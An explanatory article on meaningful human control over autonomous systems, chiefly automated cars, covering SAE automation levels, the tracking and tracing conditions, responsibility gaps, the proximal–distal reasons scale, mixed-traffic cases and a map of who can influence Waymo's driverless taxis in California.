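# Who controls an autonomous system: identifying the people involved and the gaps in meaningful human control

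## Control and responsibility when a machine acts on its own

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions for some period without a person directing each one. A familiar example is a car that steers, brakes and accelerates for itself on a motorway. The owner sits behind the wheel and, according to the manual, must watch the road and take over if something goes wrong. Engineers decided years earlier what the cameras can recognise, managers decided when the feature was ready to sell, and a regulator allowed it on the road. Who controls this car?

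Who controls an autonomous system matters because people normally answer for what they control. Philosophers, traffic engineers, psychologists and lawyers now study this question as "meaningful human control", which means control strong enough for people to remain answerable for what a system does, even when none of them operates it directly. The most developed methods come from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, and most of the worked cases involve vehicles.

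More parties might count as controllers than the opening case suggests. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) list those behind a single automated car: the driver, the carmaker, a firm that supplies the digital systems, another that supplies the machine learning, other drivers whose trips provide data, a standards agency, a traffic regulator and a licensing body. Each is a controller in the broad sense that it can affect how the system behaves, but this falls far short of controlling the car. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) pose the problem in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* with a 2016 crash in which a driver died after the software of a car in automated mode mistook a large white truck for sky. The driver was the person nearest the brake, but other people had made the software that misidentified the truck.

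### Operating, watching and riding

The traditional view is that whoever operates a machine controls it. Operational control means directly producing the system's movements or actions, such as by steering, braking or issuing a command. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) point out in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* that the road traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968 rest on this idea, with control understood as one operator's ability to steer the vehicle.

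Automation weakens the link between control and responsibility. A person is "in the loop" when the system waits for her command or approval before it acts, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while she watches and can step in. A person can perform either role badly. In a statement at United Nations talks on weapons, reproduced in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020), the United States said that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve each strike the machine recommends is exercising little judgment, if any.

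For cars, the usual vocabulary comes from the engineering body SAE International, whose standard J3016 sorts driving features into six levels. The current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

| Level | What the automation does while engaged | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained; at most it warns or brakes in an emergency | Drives |
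| 1 | Steers or manages speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and manages speed | Watches the road, supervises, intervenes when necessary |
| 3 | Does all the driving, under limited conditions | Need not supervise, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving, under limited conditions, and reaches a safe stop unaided | Rides as a passenger |
| 5 | As Level 4, wherever a typical driver could reasonably drive | Rides as a passenger |

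The "limited conditions" are the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions a system is designed to work in. They can include road types, weather, lighting, geographical limits and the presence of lane markings. A level means little unless the domain is also specified. For example, airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades because a fixed, fenced course is so easy to drive.

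The car in the opening case is at Level 2, with its owner on the loop. The level does not settle who controls the car, and the standard does not claim that it does. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, and no set of tests can conclusively verify the assignment. Someone who falls asleep in a Level 3 car still counts as the person ready to take over. SAE International also avoids the word "autonomous", which some people keep for full automation and others apply to every level. It discourages loose statements that a driver "has control" and asks anyone who uses the word "control" to qualify it carefully, because it has different technical, legal and popular meanings. The levels therefore record who is supposed to do what, but not whether that person can do it. Readers do not always understand them this way. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) found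 in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* that J3016 was still the prevalent scheme among car users, manufacturers and policymakers, but that there was a mismatch between the clarity it offers and what those audiences understand.

### Why choosing the destination is not enough

In 1985 the traffic psychologist John Michon divided driving into three levels. At the strategic level, a driver decides whether, when and where to go, and by which route. At the tactical level, she overtakes, changes lanes and picks a speed. At the operational level, she makes split-second corrections to steering and braking. The higher levels coordinate and constrain the lower ones.

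Michon's scheme describes a driver's tasks. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) try using it as a test of control, in which a person controls a vehicle to the extent that it responds to her plans, manoeuvres or operations. The test is too easy to pass. A passenger who types in an address and goes to sleep counts as being in control because the car goes where she planned, even though she may not know how it treats a cyclist at a junction and may have no way to change that. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe such people as holding very loose reins.

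Software has operational control as long as the car's movements correspond to the software's commands, so the test does not distinguish it from a human driver, even though only the human can answer for a death. If the test required a person to hold operational control at all times, then by definition nobody would control a Level 4 car, and there would be no answer to who is responsible for it. The theory needs a kind of control that can exist when nobody is driving and that requires more than identifying someone to hold responsible.

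### Where the phrase came from

That need first became pressing with weapons that, once launched, select and engage targets without further human intervention. A 2012 US Department of Defense directive required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Firlej and Taeihagh, American officials avoided the word "control" because it could suggest a tool dependent on constant human input. The campaigning organisation Article 36 preferred "control" as the stronger word. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), it introduced "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, and by 2014 the term was central to United Nations talks.

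The phrase covered several worries. Machines might be unable to tell a combatant from a civilian or to judge whether an attack is proportionate. Some critics, including the Holy See, thought it wrong in principle to let a machine decide who lives or dies, however well it performed. There might also be nobody to hold accountable after a war crime.

Many governments and scholars could endorse the phrase "meaningful human control" partly because it left so much undefined. Peter Asaro argued that a person must decide to initiate each attack, close to the time it happens. Roorda argued that commanders keep sufficient control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures beforehand, even when no human takes part in the attack. Both positions fit the phrase, but they permit different weapons. Liu and Xu wrote in 2025 that the term still had no universally accepted definition and no place in existing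 international humanitarian law.

In a 2018 document, by contrast, the US Department of Transportation stopped treating human control of automated vehicles as necessary, though many states continued to require it.

### Tracking and tracing

To supply the missing definition, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drew on the philosophy of free will. In 1998, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that a person is responsible for an ordinary action because of "guidance control", which has two parts.

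First, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons. In a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, it must allow the person to recognise a strong reason to do otherwise and act on it. An agoraphobic who sees that he ought to step outside to help someone, but cannot, does not meet this condition. Second, the process must be the person's own. She must see that her decisions affect the world and that others may react to her morally because of this, and she must base both views on appropriate evidence. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the coin toss her own method and cannot blame it for the result. Someone acting under brainwashing has not made the process her own.

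This theory is compatibilist, meaning it holds that people can be responsible even if their actions have ordinary causes. This makes it useful for thinking about machines. If responsibility depended on a special uncaused power that only humans have, handing any decision to a machine might end it. On Fischer and Ravizza's view, one can instead treat the machine as part of the process through which people act, and apply the same two requirements to that larger process. This stretches the theory, since Fischer and Ravizza wrote mainly about what happens inside one person, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have to rely on philosophers who think that minds extend into tools. The extended theory yields two conditions, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call each of them necessary.

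**Tracking** requires that a system under meaningful human control "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". This applies no matter how many layers of software and hardware separate a person from the final effect. These reasons are the intentions, plans, norms and values that can explain and justify what a person wants the system to do.

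The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief tracks a fact if the person would hold the belief if it were true and would not hold it if it were false. A well-known image classifier sorted photographs of wolves and huskies successfully, but it did so by detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A good record in familiar conditions therefore does not establish tracking, which also depends on what the system would do if the facts changed or if the people behind it had different reasons.

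**Tracing** requires at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, both what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and that others may legitimately react to her morally because of those effects and her role.

The name "tracing" comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who is too impaired to be responsible at the moment of the crash. Her responsibility traces back to her earlier choice to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea from one person's history to a chain of people and machines.

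Tracing can fail in the opening case even if no one is absent. Suppose the carmaker knows the limits of its automation but uses terms and conditions to pass all responsibility for accidents to the driver. The driver accepts it and badly overestimates what the car can do. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio observe that different people then have the knowledge and the responsibility. If nobody else in the chain has both, there is a control gap, meaning a situation the system can encounter in which no person satisfies the conditions.

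The 2018 definition of tracing is lenient, since it only requires someone to be "in a position to understand." The same paper applies a stricter standard to military commanders, saying it is doubtful that a system is under meaningful human control if its commanders do not feel that its actions are theirs. The stricter reading, which requires someone to actually accept moral responsibility, is more useful because a person who could have understood her role but never did is unlikely to have prevented anything.

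A system can satisfy both conditions without being good. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war, uses it anyway, and gets the unlawful result she wanted. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count both conditions as satisfied in this case. The attack is a crime, and the commander can be convicted of it.

The weak point of tracking is that it does not specify whose reasons are "relevant". They may be a designer's or a legislator's rather than the operator's. For example, a car should follow the traffic rules even if its driver interprets them differently. Deciding which reasons are relevant is a moral judgment, so two analysts could agree on every fact about a car and still disagree about whether it tracks the relevant ones. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio responded with a scale that orders reasons by how closely they influence the system's behaviour, which organises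 the disagreement but does not resolve it.

### Responsibility gaps

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that when nobody has enough control over a machine, nobody can be held responsible for what it does. Later authors start from this argument. A person is responsible only if she knows the relevant facts and can choose among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the manufacturer passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which specifies how the machine will behave. For example, the user is responsible if a candle burns normally and sets the house on fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

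A machine that learns upsets this arrangement because it changes its own rules while in use. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing him to miss a meeting and a lot of money to be lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had adjusted itself to the traffic in that building, and the passenger did nothing wrong. This is a responsibility gap, a harmful outcome for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. Society can give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

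Gaps in responsibility may be neither new nor a problem. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller have argued that bridges also sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and that people accept this if the risk was as low as technology allowed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci grant that some gaps are tolerable, but reply that the comparison assumes AI has standards of reasonable care as bridges do, which is the point in dispute. That seems right, though it also implies that some gaps could close as the standards mature.

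They also think that Matthias drew the problem too narrowly. Large bureaucracies produce outcomes that are nobody's fault without any machine learning, simply because so many people contribute a little. And blame is only one of the things that can go missing. They distinguish four gaps:

- A *culpability gap* leaves nobody who deserves blame. An automated car has an avoidable crash, but no individual in the chain could have predicted or prevented it.
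- A *moral accountability gap* leaves people unable to explain their own conduct to one another. A doctor relies on a diagnostic system and cannot tell the patient why she reached her diagnosis.
- A *public accountability gap* leaves citizens without an explanation from public bodies. Some US states used private contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and the contractors could not or would not disclose why it had failed.
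- An *active responsibility gap* arises when people do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. A manager at a technology company sincerely believes that her product benefits the public through its convenience, and that its effects on privacy are not her concern.

Active responsibility is forward-looking, unlike culpability and the two kinds of accountability, which concern events that have already happened. It can be missing even when there has been no accident and the software is not opaque. Tracing also has the most to offer for this kind of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that the tracing condition requires somebody along the chain to be able and motivated to act before the harm occurs, and is not just a way of finding someone to blame afterwards.

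## Proximal and distal people

Tracking requires an autonomous system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, but even one movement of a car can have many reasons behind it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio consider a car that steers right. Its driver may intend to leave the motorway. She may also be going home to get an early night, so that she is fresh for work and can do well in her profession. Each of these reasons explains the turn, and so does a road planner's decision to put the exit on that side. An analyst who wants to know who controls the car has to put these reasons in some order before deciding which of them count.

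Mecacci and Santoni de Sio order reasons on what they call a proximity scale. Reasons close to the system's movement are proximal, and reasons far from it are distal. People are proximal or distal according to the reasons they hold.

### Intentions, plans and norms

The scale comes from the philosophy of action, which studies how reasons explain what people do. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished between doing something intentionally, such as opening a door; doing something with a further intention, such as entering a flat to steal; and intending to do something without having acted on it yet, such as going to the cinema tonight. Intentions can therefore lie at different distances from an action. Anscombe also held that the concept of intention serves mainly to make sense of behaviour, since physical explanations are better at identifying its causes. On this view, a legislator's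 reasons can make sense of a car's braking even if the causal chain from the vote to the brakes is long and weak.

Michael Bratman later described how intentions about the future fit into plans. A person does not reconsider her plan at every moment, and she tries to keep her smaller intentions consistent with it. This lets her coordinate her activities over time and with other people's. Alfred Mele named intentions for the present "proximal" and intentions for later "distal".

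Joseph Raz extended the range of reasons for action beyond one person's plans. Rules and norms also organise people's smaller intentions, so they too can be reasons, and many people can share them. Donald Davidson wrote of an "accordion effect", in which one can stretch the description of a single action to include more of the reasons nested inside it, or squeeze it to include fewer, and each description may be correct.

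These philosophers were explaining what people do, but Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the same structure to explain the behaviour of a whole system, which includes people, vehicles, roads and rules. John Michon's three levels of driving fit on this scale, with steering and braking at the proximal end and route planning further out. Norms and values extend the scale beyond his levels. For a car, the scale runs roughly as follows.

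| Position | Example of a reason | Who typically holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Most proximal | Brake now | Driver |
| | Overtake this lorry | Driver |
| | Get home safely tonight | Driver or passenger |
| | Keep to the speed limit; stop and help after a crash | Legislators and regulators |
| Most distal | Protect people who use the roads | Society as a whole |

The scale is continuous, and the rows divide it for convenience. Only the relative position of two reasons matters, and an analyst may use more or fewer rows.

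The last column is approximate, because one person can have reasons at several distances from an action. For example, a driver who steers right to leave the motorway may also want to do well at work. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles and sorted their answers into 13 kinds of reasons. Policymakers and the general public mostly appeared at the distal end, and road users and passengers nearer the proximal end. Designers appeared at every level, with reasons ranging from reducing emissions for the sake of the environment to making a car log the times it runs a red light. The study gives only limited support for the scale, because the researchers took the levels from the theory and used them to sort the answers. But it does show that "a distal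 person" can only be shorthand for someone whose reasons are distal from a particular action.

### What distance measures

Distance on the scale depends on both time and generality. A proximal reason usually comes just before the behaviour it explains and explains it in detail, while a distal reason usually comes earlier and is more general. For example, a plan to drive home can be broken down into turns, lane changes and speed adjustments, but an intention to brake has no simpler parts.

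How proximal a reason is depends only on its timing relative to other reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine a vehicle on Mars whose operator on Earth intends to steer it away from a crater. The vehicle responds about 14 minutes later, but her intention is still as proximal as a reason can be, because no other reason comes between it and the turn. The same delay applies to her broader plans for the vehicle, so the order of the reasons stays the same. The example also shows that the scale doesn't measure physical distance.

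A reason can be distal in time but proximal in how specific it is. Suppose an engineer decides, years before a car goes on sale, exactly how far from an obstacle it should start braking. Her decision is distal because she makes it early, but proximal because it is as specific as a driver's decision to press the brake. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio claim only that distal reasons are "usually" more complex, and they give no rule for placing a reason like hers. Engineers make thousands of such decisions, so this gap is a serious problem for anyone who wants to measure with the scale.

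The scale also doesn't measure how much influence a person has. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, explain that a reason's "influence" depends partly on how directly it makes a behaviour understandable, as well as on how strongly it causes that behaviour. A designer may have very little causal effect on what a car does on a given evening and still satisfy the conditions for controlling it. They add that proximity helps to identify how far people are involved in a behaviour and responsible for it. This overstates what the scale can show, because nobody would think someone who plans a robbery is less to blame than the getaway driver just because her reason is more distal.

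A person may also hold a distal reason without any proximal ones. A train passenger, for example, plans to reach a city by noon but has no intentions about speed or braking. Passengers in automated cars are often in the same position, which leads Mecacci and Santoni de Sio to conclude that more automation can mean more human control. An old car responds to every movement of the pedals, but if its driver stops paying attention, it does nothing to support her plan to arrive safely. A car that detected her lapse and slowed to a stop would respond to more of her reasons. The driver in the 2016 crash wanted both to leave the driving to the car and to arrive alive, and the car could not detect that these aims had come into conflict.

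### Lucy, John and the order of priority

If a car is to respond to reasons at several distances, it needs a policy for conflicts between them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer one as an illustration, for an engineer with "imaginary—yet quite imaginable—technology". It has two rules:

1. Respond to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Respond to the most proximal reason that the first rule allows.

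They test it on two invented drivers. Lucy is going home on a foggy winter night. She is uneasy about technology, so she steers her expensive car herself, even though it could steer for her. Near a dark alley the car beeps, cuts the engine and swerves around a wreck she has not seen. She then pulls over to check on it.

Lucy's wish to steer does not conflict with any more distal reason, so under the second rule the car lets her drive. Once there is a wreck in her lane, her intention to keep going straight conflicts with her plan to get home safely, so the first rule disqualifies that intention and the car swerves. If a law banned manual driving as unsafe, her wish to steer would conflict with a more distal reason, and the car would not let her drive.

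John's car is driving him home past the same spot after a late day at work. He knows he ought to stop and help, but he does not feel like it. When the car slows down, he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The wheel goes loose, the pedals stop working, and the car pulls over with its hazard lights on and places an emergency call. A voice tells him to put on his safety vest and offer help. The duty to rescue is more distal than both John's intention to accelerate and his plan to go home. It conflicts with both, so the car responds to neither.

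If the priority is reversed, a distal reason counts only where it conflicts with nothing more proximal. Lucy's car may still beep, but it lets her steer into the wreck. John drives home, and the people in the wreck have to wait for somebody else to help. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio recognise that a policy favouring proximal reasons would give users more freedom, and that it might favour only some of those reasons. For example, a designer could let the car swerve in Lucy's case but not intervene in John's.

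There is a good case for treating the two drivers differently. Both of Lucy's reasons are her own, and by overriding one of them the car gives her what she wanted more. John's conflict is with the law and with injured strangers. Taking the wheel from him enforces a duty against his will, and whether a private car should do that is a question about the limits of state power. The scale doesn't distinguish the two conflicts, since each is between a proximal reason and a distal one. An engineer who simply applied the two rules would therefore decide the question about state power by which reason was more distal.

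Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that they are not necessarily campaigning for cars that make people stop at accidents. They describe which reasons a system should track as "a normative question on which reasonable persons and policy-makers may disagree".

### What people want and what they have reason to do

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, objects that the proximity scale orders the wrong things. Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, which are states of mind that lead someone to act, such as a belief combined with a desire, from normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of acting. Alida's motivating reason for taking an umbrella to work is that she thinks it will rain and does not want to get wet. If the day will be dry, she has no normative reason to take it. The intentions and plans on the scale are states of mind, and people can be mistaken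 at any distance, whether they are choosing an exit or a career.

Veluwenkamp argues that tracking has to concern normative reasons because the theory of responsibility behind it does. According to that theory, a drug addict lacks control because she cannot act on the good reasons she has to stop. If responsibility required only responsiveness to motives, she would easily meet the requirement, because she does act on her motives.

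The argument is persuasive, and it gives a simpler account of Lucy. She meant to keep going straight because she believed the lane was clear. It was blocked, so she had no good reason to continue, and a car that responds to the facts need not rank her intentions. John's case becomes harder. On this reading, he has a reason to stop regardless of what he wants, and the car that stops him is tracking a reason of his own. Designers can ask drivers what they want, but someone must make a moral judgment on drivers' behalf to establish what they have reason to do, so the political choice must still be made, one step earlier. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they adopted Veluwenkamp's definition of reasons as justifying considerations and then collected them through interviews, which can only record what experts believe those considerations to be.

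Veluwenkamp's second argument concerns the column of typical holders. Some reasons belong to particular people. If I should visit a woman in hospital because she is my mother, that reason is mine and not yours. Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative, where "agent" just means a person who acts. If I should visit her because the visit would produce a certain amount of happiness, then anyone who could produce as much has an equally strong reason, which makes it agent-neutral. Classical utilitarians hold that all moral reasons are of this second sort. The argument then has three premises:

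1. An account of meaningful human control should identify who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. Tracking plays an important part in identifying that person.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot play this part, because no set of reasons belongs to the operator and not to the designer.

Anyone who accepts the first two premises must therefore reject utilitarianism and similar theories, which is a lot to give up for a design method. Veluwenkamp sees three options. The first is to reject those theories. The second is to return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but this loses the support of the theory of responsibility. The third, which Veluwenkamp considers the most plausible, is to drop the second premise and let tracing alone determine who is responsible.

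It also requires the smallest change to the theory, since tracing already requires a person who understands the system and her own role in it. But the proximity scale can then no longer be used to work out who is responsible. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had written that identifying who holds a reason makes it possible to determine who is, or could be, in control, and to what extent. If Veluwenkamp is right, a car can respond perfectly to a regulator's reasons without making the regulator answerable for anything.

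### Several people at one crossing

Lucy and John each had the road to themselves. In mixed traffic, automated cars share the street with ordinary drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, whose reasons constantly conflict. They also misread one another. A pedestrian may step out because she assumes an automated car will stop, and someone who has learned such cars always stop may hold up a whole street on purpose.

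Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids have described three strategies for coordinating mixed traffic, and Mecacci and colleagues set out the drawbacks of each. First, engineers could make automated cars drive more like people, which would include breaking some traffic rules. Carmakers would then be legalising common violations without a legislature's approval. Second, people could adapt to the cars, with the help of speed limiters, alcohol interlocks or wearable devices that buzz a pedestrian who is about to do something risky. This would restrict the freedom and privacy of pedestrians who never asked for automated cars. Third, the cars could hand difficult situations back to the driver, but this would bring back the dangers of sudden handovers and defeat much of the purpose of automation.

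Mecacci and colleagues think a better question is who should control which part of the system at a given moment. They apply it to a zebra crossing and arrange the people involved in a pyramid. Pedestrians and other vulnerable road users are at level 1, drivers and passengers at level 2, the carmaker's designers at level 3 and the local road authority at level 4. By default the system responds to level 1. When levels conflict, their rule amounts to responding to the lowest level whose reasons fit with those of the levels above it, ignoring any higher level whose own reasons don't fit with those of the levels above it.

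Suppose a pedestrian is crossing lawfully and a driver does not want to stop. The driver is defying the road authority, so her reasons no longer count, and the car stops whatever she does with the pedals. If the pedestrian is instead loitering on the crossing to annoy people, his behavior conflicts with the levels above him, so priority passes to the driver. She may honk or steer carefully around him, but she may not run him over, because the safety rules at level 4 still apply.

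Mecacci and colleagues say that pedestrians and drivers are about equally close to the car's behaviour, and that they ranked pedestrians first on normative grounds, because pedestrians are more vulnerable and lose more when they lack control. This choice is easy to defend, but it shows that the proximity scale helps little when the people in conflict are all nearby, as they are in most traffic disputes. When a cyclist and a pedestrian want the same piece of road, both are at level 1, and the pyramid gives no way to choose between them.

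Tracing also causes a problem at the crossing. According to Mecacci and colleagues, designers must ensure that the system never responds to the reasons of people who lack the knowledge and awareness that a controller needs. They ask how well a pedestrian could have this knowledge and awareness, and suggest educating the public. But small children also use zebra crossings, and they will not have it. Although the safety rules would still protect a child from being hit, it is odd that she would have less claim on an approaching car than her mother does.

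### A cyclist on a road with no overtaking

In one real incident, it is less clear whose reasons should count. A Tesla with automated driving engaged caught up with a slow cyclist and stayed behind, on a road where solid double yellow lines prohibited overtaking. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues showed their 18 experts a video based on the incident. In their version, the passenger has an important meeting, the cyclist is going at half the car's speed and the opposite lane is empty.

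The two rules seem to imply that the car should stay behind the cyclist, because the passenger's wish to pass conflicts with traffic law, which is more distal. Only one expert, the only specialist in the legal aspects of automated vehicles, said that it *should* stay behind. Several others thought it should overtake, arguing that a car that stays behind a cyclist puts stress on her and holds up traffic, which can itself create danger. These counts don't show how many experts held each view, because the interviewers asked what the car would do, and the experts who said what it should do mostly did so unprompted. Still, several experts did not give priority to the more distal reason.

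The two rules don't settle whether the car should overtake, even if safety is more distal than a road marking and so overrides it whenever passing is safer. The experts cited safety on both sides. Some said that the car would follow because overtaking is risky, and others that it should overtake because following is risky. The answer then depends on who judges the risk, and the scale doesn't show who that should be. Suryana and colleagues concluded that fixed hierarchies of reasons would be hard to build into cars. They proposed that safety should always come first and that legal compliance should be the default, with tightly limited exceptions.

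One alternative to a ranking is to give each person a weight. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, simulated the same situation with three people: a policymaker who wants the car to stay in its lane, a driver who wants to save time and a cyclist who wants to feel safe. Each path *T* that the car might take receives a score

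*S(T) = B × (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃)*

where each *F* is a number from 0 to 1 for how well the path satisfies one person, averaged over the manoeuvre, and each *w* is that person's weight. The weights add up to 1. The factor *B* is largest when the weights are equal and falls to zero if anybody's weight is zero, as a penalty for leaving someone out.

With equal weights, the path that passed closest to the cyclist scored best of the four, and the one that stayed behind her scored worst. More weight on the cyclist favoured a wide pass, and more on the policymaker favoured staying behind. In places, a small change in the weights was enough to switch the best path. The close pass's success under equal weights is a reason for caution about the method. Because *F* is an average over time, a few frightening seconds may hardly lower the cyclist's score. The penalty for unequal weights, *B*, does not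 correct this, because it multiplies every path's score by the same amount and so cannot change which path scores best. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prescribe which weights are ethically right.

A companion simulation shows that a design can settle the matter without anyone appearing to decide it. In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) gave a car a monitor that requests a new path whenever any of the three people's scores falls below 0.7. Without the monitor, the car followed the cyclist all the way and the trip took 35 seconds. With it, the driver's score fell below the threshold at 11.5 seconds, the car crossed briefly into the opposite lane, and the trip took 18 seconds. Suryana and colleagues say the trigger only detects a conflict and does not resolve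 it, but in this run the planner responded by relaxing the traffic rule. The driver's impatience therefore took priority over the law, as it would under the reversed policy that would have let John drive home.

All of these proposals assume that something in the system can recognise reasons and notice when they conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio anticipated the objection that machines could not do this soon, and replied that people, road layouts and physical constraints can do much of it instead. Researchers have since begun to test whether software can do some of it too. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) gave the cyclist scenario to vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. They compared the models' decisions with and without a statement of human reasons in the instructions, while varying how close the oncoming traffic was, whether another car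 was waiting behind and how long the car had been following the cyclist. Stating the reasons moved the decisions significantly towards what experts recommended, although the models responded more to some circumstances than to others. The comparison tests whether reasons affect a model's decision or only its explanation. The researchers themselves chose the reasons and wrote them into the instructions.

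## Mapping everyone who affects the system

To find out who controls an autonomous car, an analyst has to map the people involved together with the things they act through. Putting reasons in order doesn't identify those people or show how they affect the car. For example, a legislator who wants cars to slow down near schools has to get a law passed. An engineer then has to turn the law into a limit in the software, and someone has to put up a sign that lets the car detect the school zone.

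### Components and rows

*A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems* (Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues, 2019) first divides an automated driving system into core components. It deals mainly with the vehicle and the driver, but its taxonomy also covers infrastructure and surrounding traffic. An analyst can trace the chain of control from each component back to people such as software developers and licensing authorities. For example, if a car misreads a faded road marking, the analyst can trace control of the marking back to whoever had earlier decided how often to repaint it.

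*Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) combined these categories with the proximity scale, which had previously included only people. The resulting Integrated System Proximity framework has one row each for humans, vehicles and infrastructure. Each row contains reasons and the "system control components" (people or equipment) that act on them, both arranged from distal to proximal.

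| Row | Reasons, from distal to proximal | Control components, from distal to proximal |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Values and norms; plans; intentions | Society; designers and policymakers; law enforcement; drivers and passengers |
| Vehicles | Operational design domain and legislation; the goals and limits programmed into the car | Driving software and links to outside systems; driver-assistance features and displays |
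| Infrastructure | Road design and ratings of how well a road supports automation; the goals and limits programmed into digital road systems | Traffic management centres and their messages to cars; signals, signs and road markings |

Only the people in the top row have reasons of their own. People have built the reasons in the other rows into equipment and rules. Using a simplified version of the framework, Calvert, Johnsen and George give the example in *Automated Vehicles* of a car whose sensors work badly in low light. A designer who does not want to hurt anyone can restrict the car's operational design domain to daylight, and a legislature can ban its use outside that domain. The wish not to cause harm then limits the car's use every evening, even if nobody is thinking about it.

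Placing the components is harder than the table suggests. Calvert and colleagues put the driving software towards the distal end because engineers program almost all of it in advance, but elsewhere in the same chapter they call it a proximal controller, alongside the driver. They also put a traffic management centre towards the distal end. Yet in one of their examples, the centre gives a very specific instruction, permitting a single car to cross a solid line because double-parked vehicles are blocking its lane. They concede that the placing of some components "is open to discussion" and say that the exact position is not critical. That is fair if the framework serves as a checklist to make sure nobody is forgotten. It would be a serious flaw if anyone used a component's position to measure how quickly a person can intervene, so an analyst has to find out separately how quickly and by what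 route each person can do so.

Calvert and colleagues propose a "substitution exercise" to identify the actual people in the framework. Governments, carmakers and other interested parties replace each general label, such as "vehicle designers", with names. They do the same for the vehicle and infrastructure rows. Then they check whether each human reason is reflected in some rule or piece of equipment, and who oversees it.

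### A driverless taxi in California

Waymo, a sister company of Google, was running driverless taxis in 15 American cities in November 2026, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). These are Level 4 cars, so nobody on board has to drive or supervise. An analyst can map most of the people who affect these cars in California from two kinds of document. The first is Waymo's February 2026 letter to US Senator Edward Markey about remote staff, which the Office of Senator Markey published with other companies' replies. The second is the state's rules, which the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revised that April and summarised in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

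| Who | What they can change | How fast | By what route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | The destination | Before or during a trip | The booking; a voice link to remote staff |
| Remote assistants | How the car interprets a scene; the path it considers | Seconds, once the car requests help | Answers and suggestions that the software may reject |
| Fleet managers | Where and when cars run | Minutes to days | Instructions to the whole fleet |
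| Engineers | How every car detects and handles a situation | Weeks to months | Software releases and recalls |
| Road crews | Which lanes are open | At once, if the car detects the closure | Cones, signs and barriers |
| Police and emergency officials | Where cars may go at an incident | Seconds to minutes | Traffic control, calls to the company, electronic no-go zones |
| State regulators | Whether, where and when the fleet may operate | Days | Conditions on permits |

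Waymo describes the work of its remote assistants as advice. Its letter *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the number on duty at about 70 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The assistants do not watch the cars. When a situation is ambiguous, the software sends a request, and an assistant answers within seconds while the car keeps driving itself. According to the letter, the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone replies, and it can reject a suggested path that has become unsafe. A senior American team deals with collisions and the police. This team also has a tool for prompting a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February nobody had used it outside training.

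Tesla gives similar staff more power. It told Markey in a letter that, as a last resort, they may take direct control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph. The same job can therefore belong in different places on maps of two companies' systems.

A remote assistant's advice can matter a great deal. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigator, the software then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, though nobody was hurt.

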